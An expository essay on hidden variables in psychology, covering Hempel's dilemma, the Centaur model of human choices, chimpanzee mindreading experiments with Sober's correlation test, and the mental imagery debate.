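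This worked well in Skinner's own laboratory, where he controlled the first link, but it works less well for a rat whose history nobody recorded. If the rat drinks very bitter water, one can infer that it is thirsty and predict that it will press a bar for water, without knowing whether dry food or a salt injection made it thirsty. Skinner could reply that this only relates one piece of behaviour to another, but he would then need a separate relation for each pair of effects, in addition to the nine links he already had. A drug or an electrode might also change the middle link directly, so the animal's outward circumstances are not the only way to reach it.

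### Hempel's dilemma

In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel asked whether the same argument would do away with theoretical terms in every science. By a theoretical term he meant a word such as "electron" or "habit strength" that does not stand for anything observable. He called the argument "the theoretician's dilemma", and Skinner's three links were among his examples. It can be set out as follows:

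1. The purpose of theoretical terms is to connect observations with one another.
2. Either they achieve this purpose or they do not.
3. If they do not, science does not need them.
4. If they do, then there are definite relations among the observations, and scientists could state these relations without the theoretical terms.
5. So in that case science does not need them either.
6. Therefore science does not need theoretical terms.

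Step 4 is harder to deny than it looks, because the logician William Craig had recently proved that any theory whose vocabulary divides cleanly into observational and theoretical words can be replaced by one that uses only the observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences. The replacement is usually an endless, unwieldy list, but Hempel did not want his answer to depend on that inconvenience. He rejected step 1, at least if "connect" means allowing scientists to *deduce* one observation from others. Theories also support inductive inferences, which make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

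He used white phosphorus as an illustration. Suppose that, according to a theory, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin, and catches fire in air at about 30 °C. Suppose also that the theory gives no observable test sufficient to show that something is white phosphorus. We then can't deduce from the first three properties that a lump will catch fire. No informative statement about observations alone follows from the theory, so Craig's list would contain nothing useful. Yet a chemist who found those three properties in a lump would reasonably conclude by induction that it was probably white phosphorus, and could then deduce that it would probably catch fire at about 30 °C. The chemist couldn't make this inference without the theoretical term "white phosphorus".

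Thirst plays a similar role in Miller's example. Suppose someone finds that a hot room also makes rats press the bar faster. Nobody has yet measured how heat affects their drinking or their tolerance of quinine, so a list of the relations observed so far includes nothing about either. If heat makes rats thirsty, they should also drink more and tolerate more quinine. The prediction could fail. A hot rat might press faster because it is restless, and stop drinking the bitter water after one sip.

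A sceptic can still make the same prediction without mentioning thirst by adding a rule to the list, such as "whatever increases bar-pressing usually increases drinking too". But she needs some reason to expect the rule to cover new causes, and the obvious reason is that they act on one shared state. Hempel's answer therefore supports using hidden variables to reason about untested cases. It doesn't show that thirst, or any other particular variable, names a single thing in the animal.

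### Centaur: predicting choices without a psychological theory

Hempel's sceptic could offer only a list of observed relations in place of a theory. A sceptic today can train a language model on the observations to find the relations, including ones that hold in new cases. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with Centaur, the model presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, though they hoped it would help psychologists develop a theory.

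They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain text, with the instructions followed by each choice a participant made. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices, many of them about gambling, learning from rewards, and memory. They then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on general text, and trained it further to predict the choices. This training left the original model fixed and changed only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number. It took about five days on one graphics processor.

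The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what people chose. The comparison models were existing theories of particular tasks, such as prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risks. The last three tests in the table used experiments that were not in the training data.

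| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Existing cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, a score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, against 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat them in every experiment but one. In the third row, the cognitive model had been built for two options but was tested on three, and it did little better than guessing, which would score about 1.10.

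When the researchers let Centaur play a gambling task by itself, it earned about as many points as people did and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's moves with only 35%, which suggests that it had learned something about people in particular.

The comparison is less even than it appears, because Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur was given the whole record of a person's earlier choices and could adjust to a cautious or a reckless player. Still, anyone persuaded by Skinner's argument would hope for a large and general predictive success like this one. Awkwardly, though, Centaur has many hidden states of its own. Nobody put them there as claims about psychology, and nobody needs to understand them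 to use the predictions.

Critics accept most of the predictions but question what anyone learns from them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) makes three objections. The first is that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely, so it is unclear whether the model reproduces many of the effects that matter for psychological theory. A model can have a good average score over thousands of choices and still miss the pattern an experiment was designed to find. The second is that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and its behaviour becomes wildly implausible when an experiment is changed in simple ways. Critics' examples reported in Science (2025) included recalling far too many digits and responding with superhuman reaction times. The third is that even if Centaur behaved like a person throughout, predicting behaviour would not explain it.

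The second objection is the most useful here because it shows what a posited hidden state can contribute. A model with a small short-term store implies that people will fail to recall long lists of digits, including lists no one has tested. Centaur has no such store, so whether it fails at the same length as people depends on how its training generalizes. A supporter could respond by adding more memory experiments to Psych-101. That might correct Centaur's performance on digits, but researchers would still have to discover any other limits it lacks.

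*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 critique, challenges a further inference, from similar behaviour to similar mechanisms. It sensibly recommends looking closely at the training data before drawing conclusions from a model's performance, since language models often succeed by picking up statistical cues that people never notice. Binz and colleagues did find that, after the extra training, Centaur's internal states predicted participants' brain activity better than Llama's did. But two systems can carry related information without processing it in the same way.

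Prediction without explanation is still useful. Musslick (2025) compares the idea of a simulated participant to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, since both would let researchers try things out quickly. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. As a formal model, this hypothesis fitted the choices better than the three theories in the original study but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5 on a measure of fit where lower is better).

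The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the new rule had not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new model did as well as Centaur, scoring 71.7, and was short enough to read. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a more general success. A system called GeCCo has a language model write cognitive models as computer code, and these matched or beat both Centaur and the best handwritten models.

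Readable models like this can therefore predict as well as Centaur, at least on the tasks where researchers have compared them. They also give psychologists specific questions to test, such as whether people under time pressure rely more on the best expert. The fit alone does not show that anyone calculates a weighted average in their head. Until there is evidence of that, the average is a convenient intervening variable in the 1948 sense.

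## Chimpanzees and seeing: a statistical test for a hidden variable

Psychologists asked whether a rat knows more about a maze than its errors show. They have also asked whether chimpanzees themselves explain behaviour by hidden states. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked this in "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" They used *theory of mind* to mean the ability to attribute unobservable mental states to oneself and others.

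Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee leaves a banana alone because a higher-ranking one is looking at it. She may believe that her rival sees the banana, which would make her a *mindreader*. Or she may have learned only that rivals go for food they are facing, which would make her a *behaviour-reader*. Either way she has a belief, which nobody can observe. The dispute is over whether that belief is about her rival's seeing, which nobody can observe either.

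### Competing for food

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) made chimpanzees compete for food. A subordinate and a dominant animal waited in rooms on either side of a third, and both could look into it under half-raised doors. In the most important test, one piece of food lay in the open and another lay behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Dominants took almost everything they could see and reach. The nine subordinates, tested in 27 different pairs, went for the hidden piece much more often than for the one in the open.

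A subordinate could have done this by waiting to see where the dominant went and then going the other way. The experimenters therefore gave her a short head start, so she had to choose before the dominant came in. On some trials they also kept the dominant's door shut, so the subordinate had no behaviour to watch.

A second set of experiments tested whether it mattered what the dominant had seen earlier. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, hid one piece of fruit behind one of two cloth bags while the subordinate watched. Sometimes the dominant watched too, sometimes her door was shut, and sometimes she saw the first hiding place but not a later move to the other bag. The experimenters tested nine subordinates in 33 pairs, with 16 trials for each pair. The subordinates got more fruit when the dominant had missed the hiding or the move. Eight of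 the nine showed the difference in each comparison, and the other showed none.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the barrier test with seven chimpanzees. They objected to counting the food a subordinate ended up with, because the dominant usually takes the visible piece and leaves the hidden one. They argued that the better measure is which piece the subordinate goes for first. Their subordinates ended up with more hidden food but showed no tendency to go for it first. Of 19 pairs, the subordinate reached first for the hidden piece more often in four, for the visible piece more often in eight, and for neither more often in seven. In later experiments, even the animals that tended to approach the hidden food treated barriers that blocked the rival's view no differently from barriers that did not.

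The two laboratories had used different arenas, and the pieces of food were closer together in the repeat. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found the preference for hidden food again in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, but only in some testing spaces. They suggest that the layout changes how intense the competition is, and so which strategy the animals use. So the preference is probably real, but it can easily disappear when the layout changes.

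### Why more controls may not help

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that experiments of this kind could not settle the matter even if they always worked. A mindreading chimpanzee has to work out what her rival sees from something observable, such as which way the rival is facing. She must therefore already have the behavioural category "facing the food" and know what usually follows. But then she can predict the rival's next move from that knowledge alone. Andrews and others call this *the logical problem*.

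One of the 2001 experiments illustrates the argument. A dominant chimpanzee (Povinelli and Vonk call him Joe) watches food being hidden, and then a different dominant, Mary, comes in to compete. The subordinate is bolder with Mary. The subordinate may think that Mary didn't see the food and so doesn't know where it is. Or she may think that Joe would go for the food because he was there and facing it, while Mary probably won't because she wasn't there. Any control that changes what the rival has seen also changes where the rival was or which way it was facing.

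Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories such as "threat display" and use them to predict what other animals will do, so their view is not a return to behaviourism. They also suggest why people find the mindreading explanation so natural. Humans may have inherited the same system for categorising behaviour and later evolved a second system that redescribes the behaviour in mental terms. If so, we would interpret chimpanzees' behaviour in mental terms even if chimpanzees do not interpret behaviour that way themselves.

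Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, reply that behaviour-reading explanations need a new rule for almost every experiment, and that there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues that the experiments put the mindreading hypothesis at serious risk of failing but did not do the same for its rivals. Almost any result is compatible with some rival, so a sceptic who wants to weaken the evidence should identify a confounding factor in the experiment.

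Both sides also appeal to simplicity. Tomasello and Call say that one ability explains many results, while Povinelli and Vonk say that mindreading adds a belief that isn't needed to explain them. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes two versions of Povinelli and Vonk's argument. One concludes that we should stay silent about whether chimpanzees have the extra belief, and the other concludes that they lack it. If there is no evidence for the belief, silence is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the belief is absent. So if Povinelli and Vonk are right about the experiments, psychologists should be agnostic about whether chimpanzees mindread.

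### Two tasks instead of one

Sober had already proposed a way to get beyond agnosticism. *Black box inference* (Sober, 1998) describes a procedure for testing a model with intermediate variables against a model without them, and applies it to chimpanzees as well as to a conditioning experiment. The procedure requires at least two kinds of behaviour. If a psychologist records only how often one circumstance leads to one response, a chain with two hidden links can fit the record as well as a chain with one, or with none. Two responses can tell a fork from a pair of separate lines:

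- *Separate causes:* the circumstances affect each response directly.
- *Shared hidden state:* the circumstances affect one hidden state, which affects both responses.

Miller's argument for thirst counted the links in two such models. Sober's looks at how often the responses occur together.

Sober later illustrated the idea with two experiments that Melis, Call and Tomasello had published in 2006. In one, a chimpanzee could steal food from a human competitor by reaching through a clear tunnel or an opaque one. In the other, she could use a noisy trapdoor or a quiet one. Chimpanzees strongly preferred the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. Sober proposed giving the same animal both tasks, one right after the other.

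Hold the circumstances fixed, with the same competitor in the same place and the same food. Let T be the choice of the opaque tunnel and Q the choice of the quiet trapdoor. If the circumstances affect the two choices separately, each choice has its own probability, and the chance of both is the product:

P(T and Q) = P(T) × P(Q)

In that case, we learn nothing more about which trapdoor she will choose by finding out which tunnel she chose. Philosophers say that the circumstances *screen off* one choice from the other.

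Now suppose instead that the circumstances produce a hidden state with probability h. It might be the belief that the competitor will notice a careless thief. A chimpanzee in that state chooses the opaque tunnel with probability t₁, and a chimpanzee not in it does so with probability t₀. The corresponding probabilities for the quiet trapdoor are q₁ and q₀. Once we know whether she is in the state, the choices are independent. But we don't know, so we have to average over the two possibilities:

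P(T) = h·t₁ + (1 − h)·t₀

P(Q) = h·q₁ + (1 − h)·q₀

P(T and Q) = h·t₁·q₁ + (1 − h)·t₀·q₀

Subtracting the product of the first two from the third gives

P(T and Q) − P(T) × P(Q) = h(1 − h)(t₁ − t₀)(q₁ − q₀)

If the state makes both secretive choices more likely, the right-hand side is positive whenever h is between 0 and 1. The choices then stay correlated even when the circumstances are fixed, because her choice of tunnel is evidence about her hidden state, which affects her choice of trapdoor.

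Suppose that h is 0.5, that a chimpanzee in the state makes each secretive choice with probability 0.9, and that otherwise she chooses at random. She then chooses the opaque tunnel with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the same goes for the quiet trapdoor. She makes both secretive choices with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. Compare this with a model in which separate causes give each choice a probability of 0.7:

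| Choices | Separate causes | Shared hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque tunnel, quiet trapdoor | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Opaque tunnel, noisy trapdoor | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Clear tunnel, quiet trapdoor | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Clear tunnel, noisy trapdoor | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Both models predict the same results for each task on its own, but they differ on how the results of the two tasks are related. With a shared state, a chimpanzee who has just used the opaque tunnel then uses the quiet trapdoor about 76% of the time, compared with about 57% for one who has just used the clear tunnel. With separate causes, both figures are 70%.

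### What the test assumes

The difference in the table is small for a field that works with so few animals. If the results of 100 paired trials matched the right-hand column exactly, the usual chi-squared test for independence would give 3.63, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. An experimenter would need more than 200 paired trials for an 80% chance of reaching significance.

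In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober recommends comparing models by a score instead of accepting or rejecting them one at a time. The score, which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised, is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable quantities in the model. A model that allows a correlation has one more adjustable quantity than a model that doesn't. For the same 100 trials, the extra quantity would add about 1.75 for better fit and subtract 1, so the model that allows a correlation would score slightly higher.

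Pooling 200 trials from a few chimpanzees could also produce the correlation when no hidden state changes from trial to trial. Suppose half the animals are cautious by temperament and make each secretive choice with probability 0.9, while the rest choose at random. Their pooled trials would give exactly the right-hand column. The experimenter should therefore look for the correlation within each animal and rule out anything temporary that might affect both choices, such as hunger or fear.

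Attention is a particular problem. *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* proposes that chimpanzees searching for food usually ignore people who are not competing with them, and follow a pointing hand better when something makes them attend to the person. If a chimpanzee's attention to the competitor varies, she might be careful on both tasks at some times and careless on both at others, even if she follows a separate rule for each.

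Success at the first task must not affect the second choice, and the hidden state must last long enough to influence both. The state must also vary while the circumstances stay the same. If the sight of a competitor *always* produces the belief, h is 1 and the correlation disappears, even though the belief still influences both choices. Failing to find a correlation would therefore be weak evidence against a shared state. This is a practical concern because the animals in the original tunnel and trapdoor experiments strongly preferred the secretive choice, which may leave little variation to correlate.

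### Noticing or detecting

Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, argues that even if an experimenter deals with all of this and finds the correlation, it won't show that chimpanzees mindread. Both hypotheses attribute beliefs to the chimpanzee, so both contain intermediate variables. Sober gives the behaviour-reader two unconnected rules, one about lines of sight and one about noise. But the behaviour-reader that Povinelli and Vonk describe knows a lot about behaviour, including abstract categories and the statistical relations between them, so it could connect the two rules.

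A mindreader connects them through the thought that the competitor will *notice*. Andrews suggests that a behaviour-reader could use the idea of *detection*, which means only responding to whether something is present. Litmus paper, which has no mind, detects acid in this sense. A chimpanzee might have learned that she keeps her food when nobody detects her, for example when she hides behind a rock or holds back her usual food call. She would then choose both the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor for the same reason, so her choices would be correlated just as a mindreader's would.

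Much of Sober's test survives the objection. A correlation would count against a list of unconnected rules, the kind of explanation Tomasello and Call find ad hoc. The test can support the claim that one state influences both choices, but h, t₁ and q₁ in the formula don't depend on what the state is about. To learn about its content, psychologists need to know when it arises and what else it affects. They could try situations in which a rival can detect a thief without noticing her, if anyone can specify what detecting without noticing would involve for an animal.

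Andrews suspects that the difference will not survive this kind of scrutiny. In some passages, sceptics seem to count any concept that groups different behaviours by their common mental cause as evidence of a theory of mind. Functionalists could hardly object, since they take a concept of seeing to be a concept of whatever plays the role of seeing. Andrews concludes that mindreaders differ in the content of their knowledge about behaviour, rather than in having an extra link in the chain, and that in some cases knowing the regularities in behaviour *is* knowing about mental states.

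*Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) rejects Sober's attempt to answer the logical problem by scoring psychologists' models for simplicity and fit, but applies the same kind of scoring to the models that chimpanzees might use to predict one another. It argues that mindreading models could give chimpanzees an advantage. That would be a reason to expect natural selection to favour mindreading, though it would take experiments to show that selection had done so.

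### Buckets, barriers and false beliefs

Povinelli and Vonk proposed their own way around the logical problem, adapted from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. In their test, a chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and everything goes dark. She puts on a blue one and can still see. She then meets two people, one wearing each bucket, and can beg from either. She has never seen how anyone behaves in such a bucket, and the colours are arbitrary, so she has no rule about other people's behaviour to go by. Povinelli and Vonk said that if she begs from the person in blue, we could be highly confident that she thinks of that person as seeing her.

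Human infants can make this kind of inference. Karg and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment in which some infants tried on ordinary blindfolds and others tried on trick ones they could see through. When a blindfolded adult later turned towards an object, the infants who had worn the ordinary kind were less likely to follow her gaze. Andrews reports that chimpanzees have since passed a version of the test in the study by Karg and colleagues, and that ravens have passed one in another study.

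She had argued before these results that passing the test would not be decisive. A chimpanzee in the red bucket may learn that she can't *do* things while wearing it, and expect the same of people who wear it. An experimenter could test the simplest version of this idea with a person whose hands are tied, who can see but do very little. A theorist who thinks chimpanzees only read behaviour could then change the rule to "can't respond to things at a distance", but that comes close to describing not seeing.

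Philosophers commenting on Premack and Woodruff's 1978 article proposed a different test. In that study, a chimpanzee named Sarah watched films of a person struggling with a problem and picked photographs of the solution. But she might have picked whatever *she* took to be the solution, without thinking about what the person believed. To rule this out, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman each suggested using a case in which the other individual is wrong. In Harman's version, one chimpanzee watches a second see a banana go into one of two pots. Someone then moves the banana while the second chimpanzee is distracted. If the first chimpanzee expects the second to reach into the original pot, the first chimpanzee has some idea of belief.

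In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tried a false-belief test on children, using a story about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out. The youngest children tended to say that Maxi would look where the chocolate was, while most of the older ones said he would look where he had left it. The food-competition experiment of 2001 included a misinformed dominant chimpanzee, but it was not a full false-belief test, because the subordinate only had to realise that the dominant did not know where the fruit was, not predict where she would wrongly look.

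In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues tested that prediction in apes by tracking their eyes as they watched films. The apes tended to look towards where an actor wrongly believed an object was before he reached for it. A behaviour-reader could anticipate the same reach by using the rule that people search for an object where it was when they last faced it.

Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate*, combined the false-belief test with the bucket test to deal with that rule. Apes were first introduced to a new kind of barrier, which some experienced as opaque and others as see-through. They then watched a film in which an actor saw an object go under one of two boxes and went behind the barrier. While he was there, the object moved to the other box and then disappeared. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked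 towards the first box, anticipating his mistake. All the apes had watched the same film, so no rule about the behaviour in it could explain the difference between the groups. They must have carried over something from their own experience with the barrier.

Dogs apparently do not do this, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*. If this difference between dogs and apes holds up, it will be hard to explain by general learning about barriers, because dogs can surely learn about barriers too. Some researchers have moved on to other mental states. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* treats the 2000 experiment as evidence that chimpanzees can take account of what others see, and investigates whether they can also take account of what others like.

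That reading is reasonable for the apes in the 2019 study if "see" means something like "get information through a line of sight". Andrews's point still applies to any richer sense of "see". The apes used a fact about their own access to things to predict someone else's mistake, but we can't tell from the films whether they also thought of the actor as having an experience like theirs.

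## Mental images: when rival hidden models predict the same behaviour

Sober's test can distinguish a shared hidden state from separate causes because the two models predict different results when the same animal does two tasks. Psychologists have found it harder to choose between two models of what happens when someone pictures an object. They have argued over these models since the 1970s, and supporters of each have usually been able to explain results that seemed to favour the other.

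### Turning objects and crossing islands

In Shepard and Metzler's *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs of line drawings, pulling one lever for "same" and another for "different". Each drawing showed a chain of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object at different angles. In the other half, the two objects were mirror images, so no rotation would make them match. Using mirror images kept people from relying on a feature that only one of the objects had.

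When two matching objects were at the same angle, people took about one second to answer. Their times rose in a straight line as the angle between the objects grew, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. People matched objects turned in depth as quickly as objects turned in the plane of the page. This is surprising if they were comparing the flat drawings, since turning an object in depth changes the whole drawing, while turning it in the plane only tilts it. All eight people said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. If they did, they turned it at about 60 degrees per second.

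However, nobody had told the participants to use images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some researchers think people compare the objects piece by piece, and that others doubt the task involves imagery at all.

Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, did tell people to use images. Eleven students memorised a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks, redrawing it until they could put each landmark within 0.64 cm of its true position. Then, with the map out of sight, they pictured it and focused on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when the speck arrived. Across the 21 different distances between landmarks, average response times rose with distance in almost a straight line, with a correlation of 0.97.

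Scanning a longer path might take more time only because the path passes more things, so another experiment used letters spaced along a line. People took longer to reach a more distant letter even when they passed the same number of letters. The researchers also gave the island map to a control group, who only had to say as quickly as possible whether the second landmark was on it. These people answered faster, and the correlation between their response times and distance was just 0.09. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that distance affects response times only when people scan an image.

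### Pictures or descriptions

On the *picture theory*, an image is something like a display on a computer screen, though nobody in the debate thinks there is a literal picture in the head for a little man to look at. The image's parts are arranged like the parts of the scene, so a person who scans from the hut to the well has to cross what lies between them. To imagine rotating an object, the person moves this arrangement through many small steps.

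On the rival theory, images are made of the same sort of inner descriptions as other thoughts, such as "the hut is west of the well". Psychologists call such a description a *proposition*. It is more abstract than a sentence, since an English sentence and its French translation can express the same proposition. A description doesn't have to be crossed, so the theory needs another explanation for why longer distances take longer.

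The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn explains these response times by tacit knowledge. In *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002), he argues that people asked to imagine something take this as a request to simulate what they would see if it really happened. They know that a real speck takes longer to fly further, so they let more time pass before pressing the button. They can do this without cheating or even noticing.

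Pylyshyn illustrates this with a box that gives out long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order is reversed. An engineer could search the wiring for the cause and never find it, because the pulses are English words in Morse code and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e, except after c". Similarly, he thinks the straight line in the map experiment comes from what people know about moving objects, and reveals little about their cognitive architecture.

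We can test whether a pattern comes from people's beliefs and goals by changing those and seeing whether the pattern changes too. A change of belief does not directly alter the architecture, so a pattern that comes from the architecture should stay the same. Pylyshyn had argued in 1981 that neither scanning nor rotation is fixed in this way, because the results depend heavily on the instructions and the exact task. His explanation also fits the control group, who were not asked to simulate a journey and whose times did not depend on distance.

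Another of the map groups is harder for Pylyshyn to explain. People in this group "zoomed in" on the first landmark until the rest of the island was out of view, and could answer only once they "saw" the second. The instructions did not mention a speck or tell them to scan, yet their response times had a correlation of 0.89 with distance. He could say that they were simulating a shift of gaze. But Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that people who scanned quickly when looking at something real also tended to scan quickly in imagery. Tacit knowledge can explain this only if people know roughly how fast they themselves scan, which is possible but an extra assumption. On the picture theory, one would expect the correlation if seeing and imagining share a mechanism.

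### How to trade a representation for a process

The psychologist John Anderson thought that both sides expected their data to settle more than it could. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978), he points out that a theory predicts behaviour only when it specifies both a representation and the processes that use it, so experiments test the two together. A change to the processes can cancel the effect of a change to the representation, leaving the predicted behaviour the same.

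Suppose that a picture model has three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an inner picture, T transforms one picture into another, and D turns the result into a response. The response to S is then D(T(E(S))). Now let f be a rule that translates every picture into a description without losing any distinctions, and let f⁻¹ be the rule that translates it back. A description model can use these processes:

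- E\*(S) = f(E(S))
- T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
- D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

The description model's response to S is D\*(T\*(E\*(S))). Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, which leaves D(T(E(S))), the picture model's response. If each step also takes as long as the matching step in the picture model, the response times will be the same too. The argument also works in the other direction, starting with a description model.

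This looks like a trick, since the description model keeps turning its descriptions back into pictures. Anderson replies that the formula proves only that a mimic exists, and that there may be simpler ones. His example is recognising a tilted letter R. In his picture model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares, which the mind turns a little at a time until the letter is upright. In his description model, the letter is a list of strokes, with a number for the angle of its main axis. The mind changes this number a little at a time until the list describes an upright letter. Both models take longer when the tilt is larger, but the description model never builds a grid.

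Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that a description should be especially easy to turn by 180 degrees, because one could swap "left" with "right" and "top" with "bottom". Yet people take longer to turn a mental image by 180 degrees than by 45. Anderson replied that the picture theory has the same difficulty. A computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees in one step as easily as by one degree, so the picture theorist must also add the assumption that the mind works in small steps. That assumption feels natural for pictures because we are used to seeing real objects turn gradually, but it doesn't follow from having a picture.

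An experiment can still refute a particular pairing of representation and process, along with every other pairing that makes the same predictions. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. In particular, he denied that description models deserve equal credit just because they can account for the data that support image models. This complaint is reasonable if the theorist adjusted the description model only after seeing the results. Anderson accepts that predicting a result in advance counts in a model's favour, but says the credit belongs to the representation and process together.

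Anderson also accepts that a mimic can be too complicated or too wasteful to believe. Some experiments suggested that people match complex shapes as fast as simple ones, but slow down with longer strings of words. A theorist who thinks the mind stores both in the same format would have to say that it processes words more slowly than it could, which Anderson calls "outrageously inefficient". So efficiency might show that there are two formats, but he doubts that it could ever show that one of them is pictorial.

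### Searching a list in memory

Anderson mentioned that behaviour also seemed unable to settle whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. In an experiment Saul Sternberg published in 1966, people memorised a list of one to six digits, then saw a digit and said whether it was on the list. They took about 400 milliseconds plus another 40 for each digit on the list. Sternberg inferred that they compared the new digit with the remembered ones in turn, at 40 milliseconds each.

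He had a good argument against one kind of all-at-once search. Suppose all the comparisons start together and each takes 40 milliseconds on average, but times vary between comparisons. When the digit is not on the list, the person has to wait for the slowest comparison, and a longer list is more likely to include a slow one. Average times therefore rise with the length of the list, but by less with each extra digit, which isn't what Sternberg found.

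However, this assumes that each comparison runs as fast in company as it does alone. Suppose instead that the comparisons share a fixed capacity, so that with four still running, each runs at a quarter of its full speed. If the times vary randomly in the simplest way (an exponential distribution), one of the comparisons will finish every 40 milliseconds on average, however many are running. The average times, in milliseconds, are then as follows:

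| Digits on the list | One at a time | All at once, at full speed | All at once, sharing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440 | 440 |
| 2 | 480 | 460 | 480 |
| 4 | 560 | 483 | 560 |
| 6 | 640 | 498 | 640 |

The straight line rules out the third column but can't distinguish the second from the fourth. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, says the line mainly shows that capacity is limited. He complains that psychologists kept treating straight lines as evidence of one-at-a-time search long after he and others had pointed this out. Some defended one-at-a-time search as the simpler hypothesis, but he thinks simplicity is often "in the eye of the theorist". Others treated it as a harmless convention, but he warns that such conventions soon become accepted as fact.

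By then he also had better tests, one of which keeps the length of the list fixed. Suppose the list has two items and the experimenter can slow either comparison separately, perhaps by making that item easier to confuse with the one on the screen. A normal comparison takes 40 milliseconds and a slowed one takes 60. With one-at-a-time search, the total is 80 milliseconds if neither is slow, 100 if one is, and 120 if both are, so each delay adds 20. With all-at-once search, the person waits only for the slower comparison, so the totals are 40, 60 and 60, and the second delay adds nothing. If the times vary randomly, the second delay does add some time in all-at-once search, but less than the first.

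Sharing capacity no longer confuses the result, because the number of items stays the same. The test works only if the experimenter can slow one comparison without affecting the other. When psychologists later applied a more sensitive version to memory search, they found strong evidence that people sometimes search one item at a time and sometimes all at once, depending on the person and the timing of the items.

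### Brains, and people who see no images

Anderson thought that direct observation of the brain could in principle settle the imagery debate too. If researchers found a grid of activity on the brain's surface that matched the imagined object, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that there was a picture. He considered such a finding unlikely and the indirect evidence of his time weak. For example, the right half of the brain seemed better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones, but both halves might use descriptions in the same format and apply different procedures to them.

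Some brain areas are laid out roughly as maps of what the eyes see, and researchers have since looked for activity there when people imagine things. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) held that knowledge of the brain was crucial for settling the debate. Pylyshyn had already argued that even if all the reported findings were true, it would not follow that images are laid out in space. He has a point, because activity in a map-like area doesn't show that the mind uses the layout. The evidence would be stronger if disturbing part of the map stopped people from scanning across the matching part of the image.

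Another kind of evidence comes from people who can't form visual images, a condition that the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named *aphantasia* in 2015. If turning an object in the mind meant watching an image turn, these people should fail Shepard and Metzler's task, or do it in a way that doesn't make their response times rise in a straight line with the angle. Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson reported in 2024 that people with aphantasia were slower but more accurate than others at such tasks, and that their times also rose in a straight line with the angle. People with aphantasia were more likely to describe working the answer out analytically, and less likely to describe turning the whole object.

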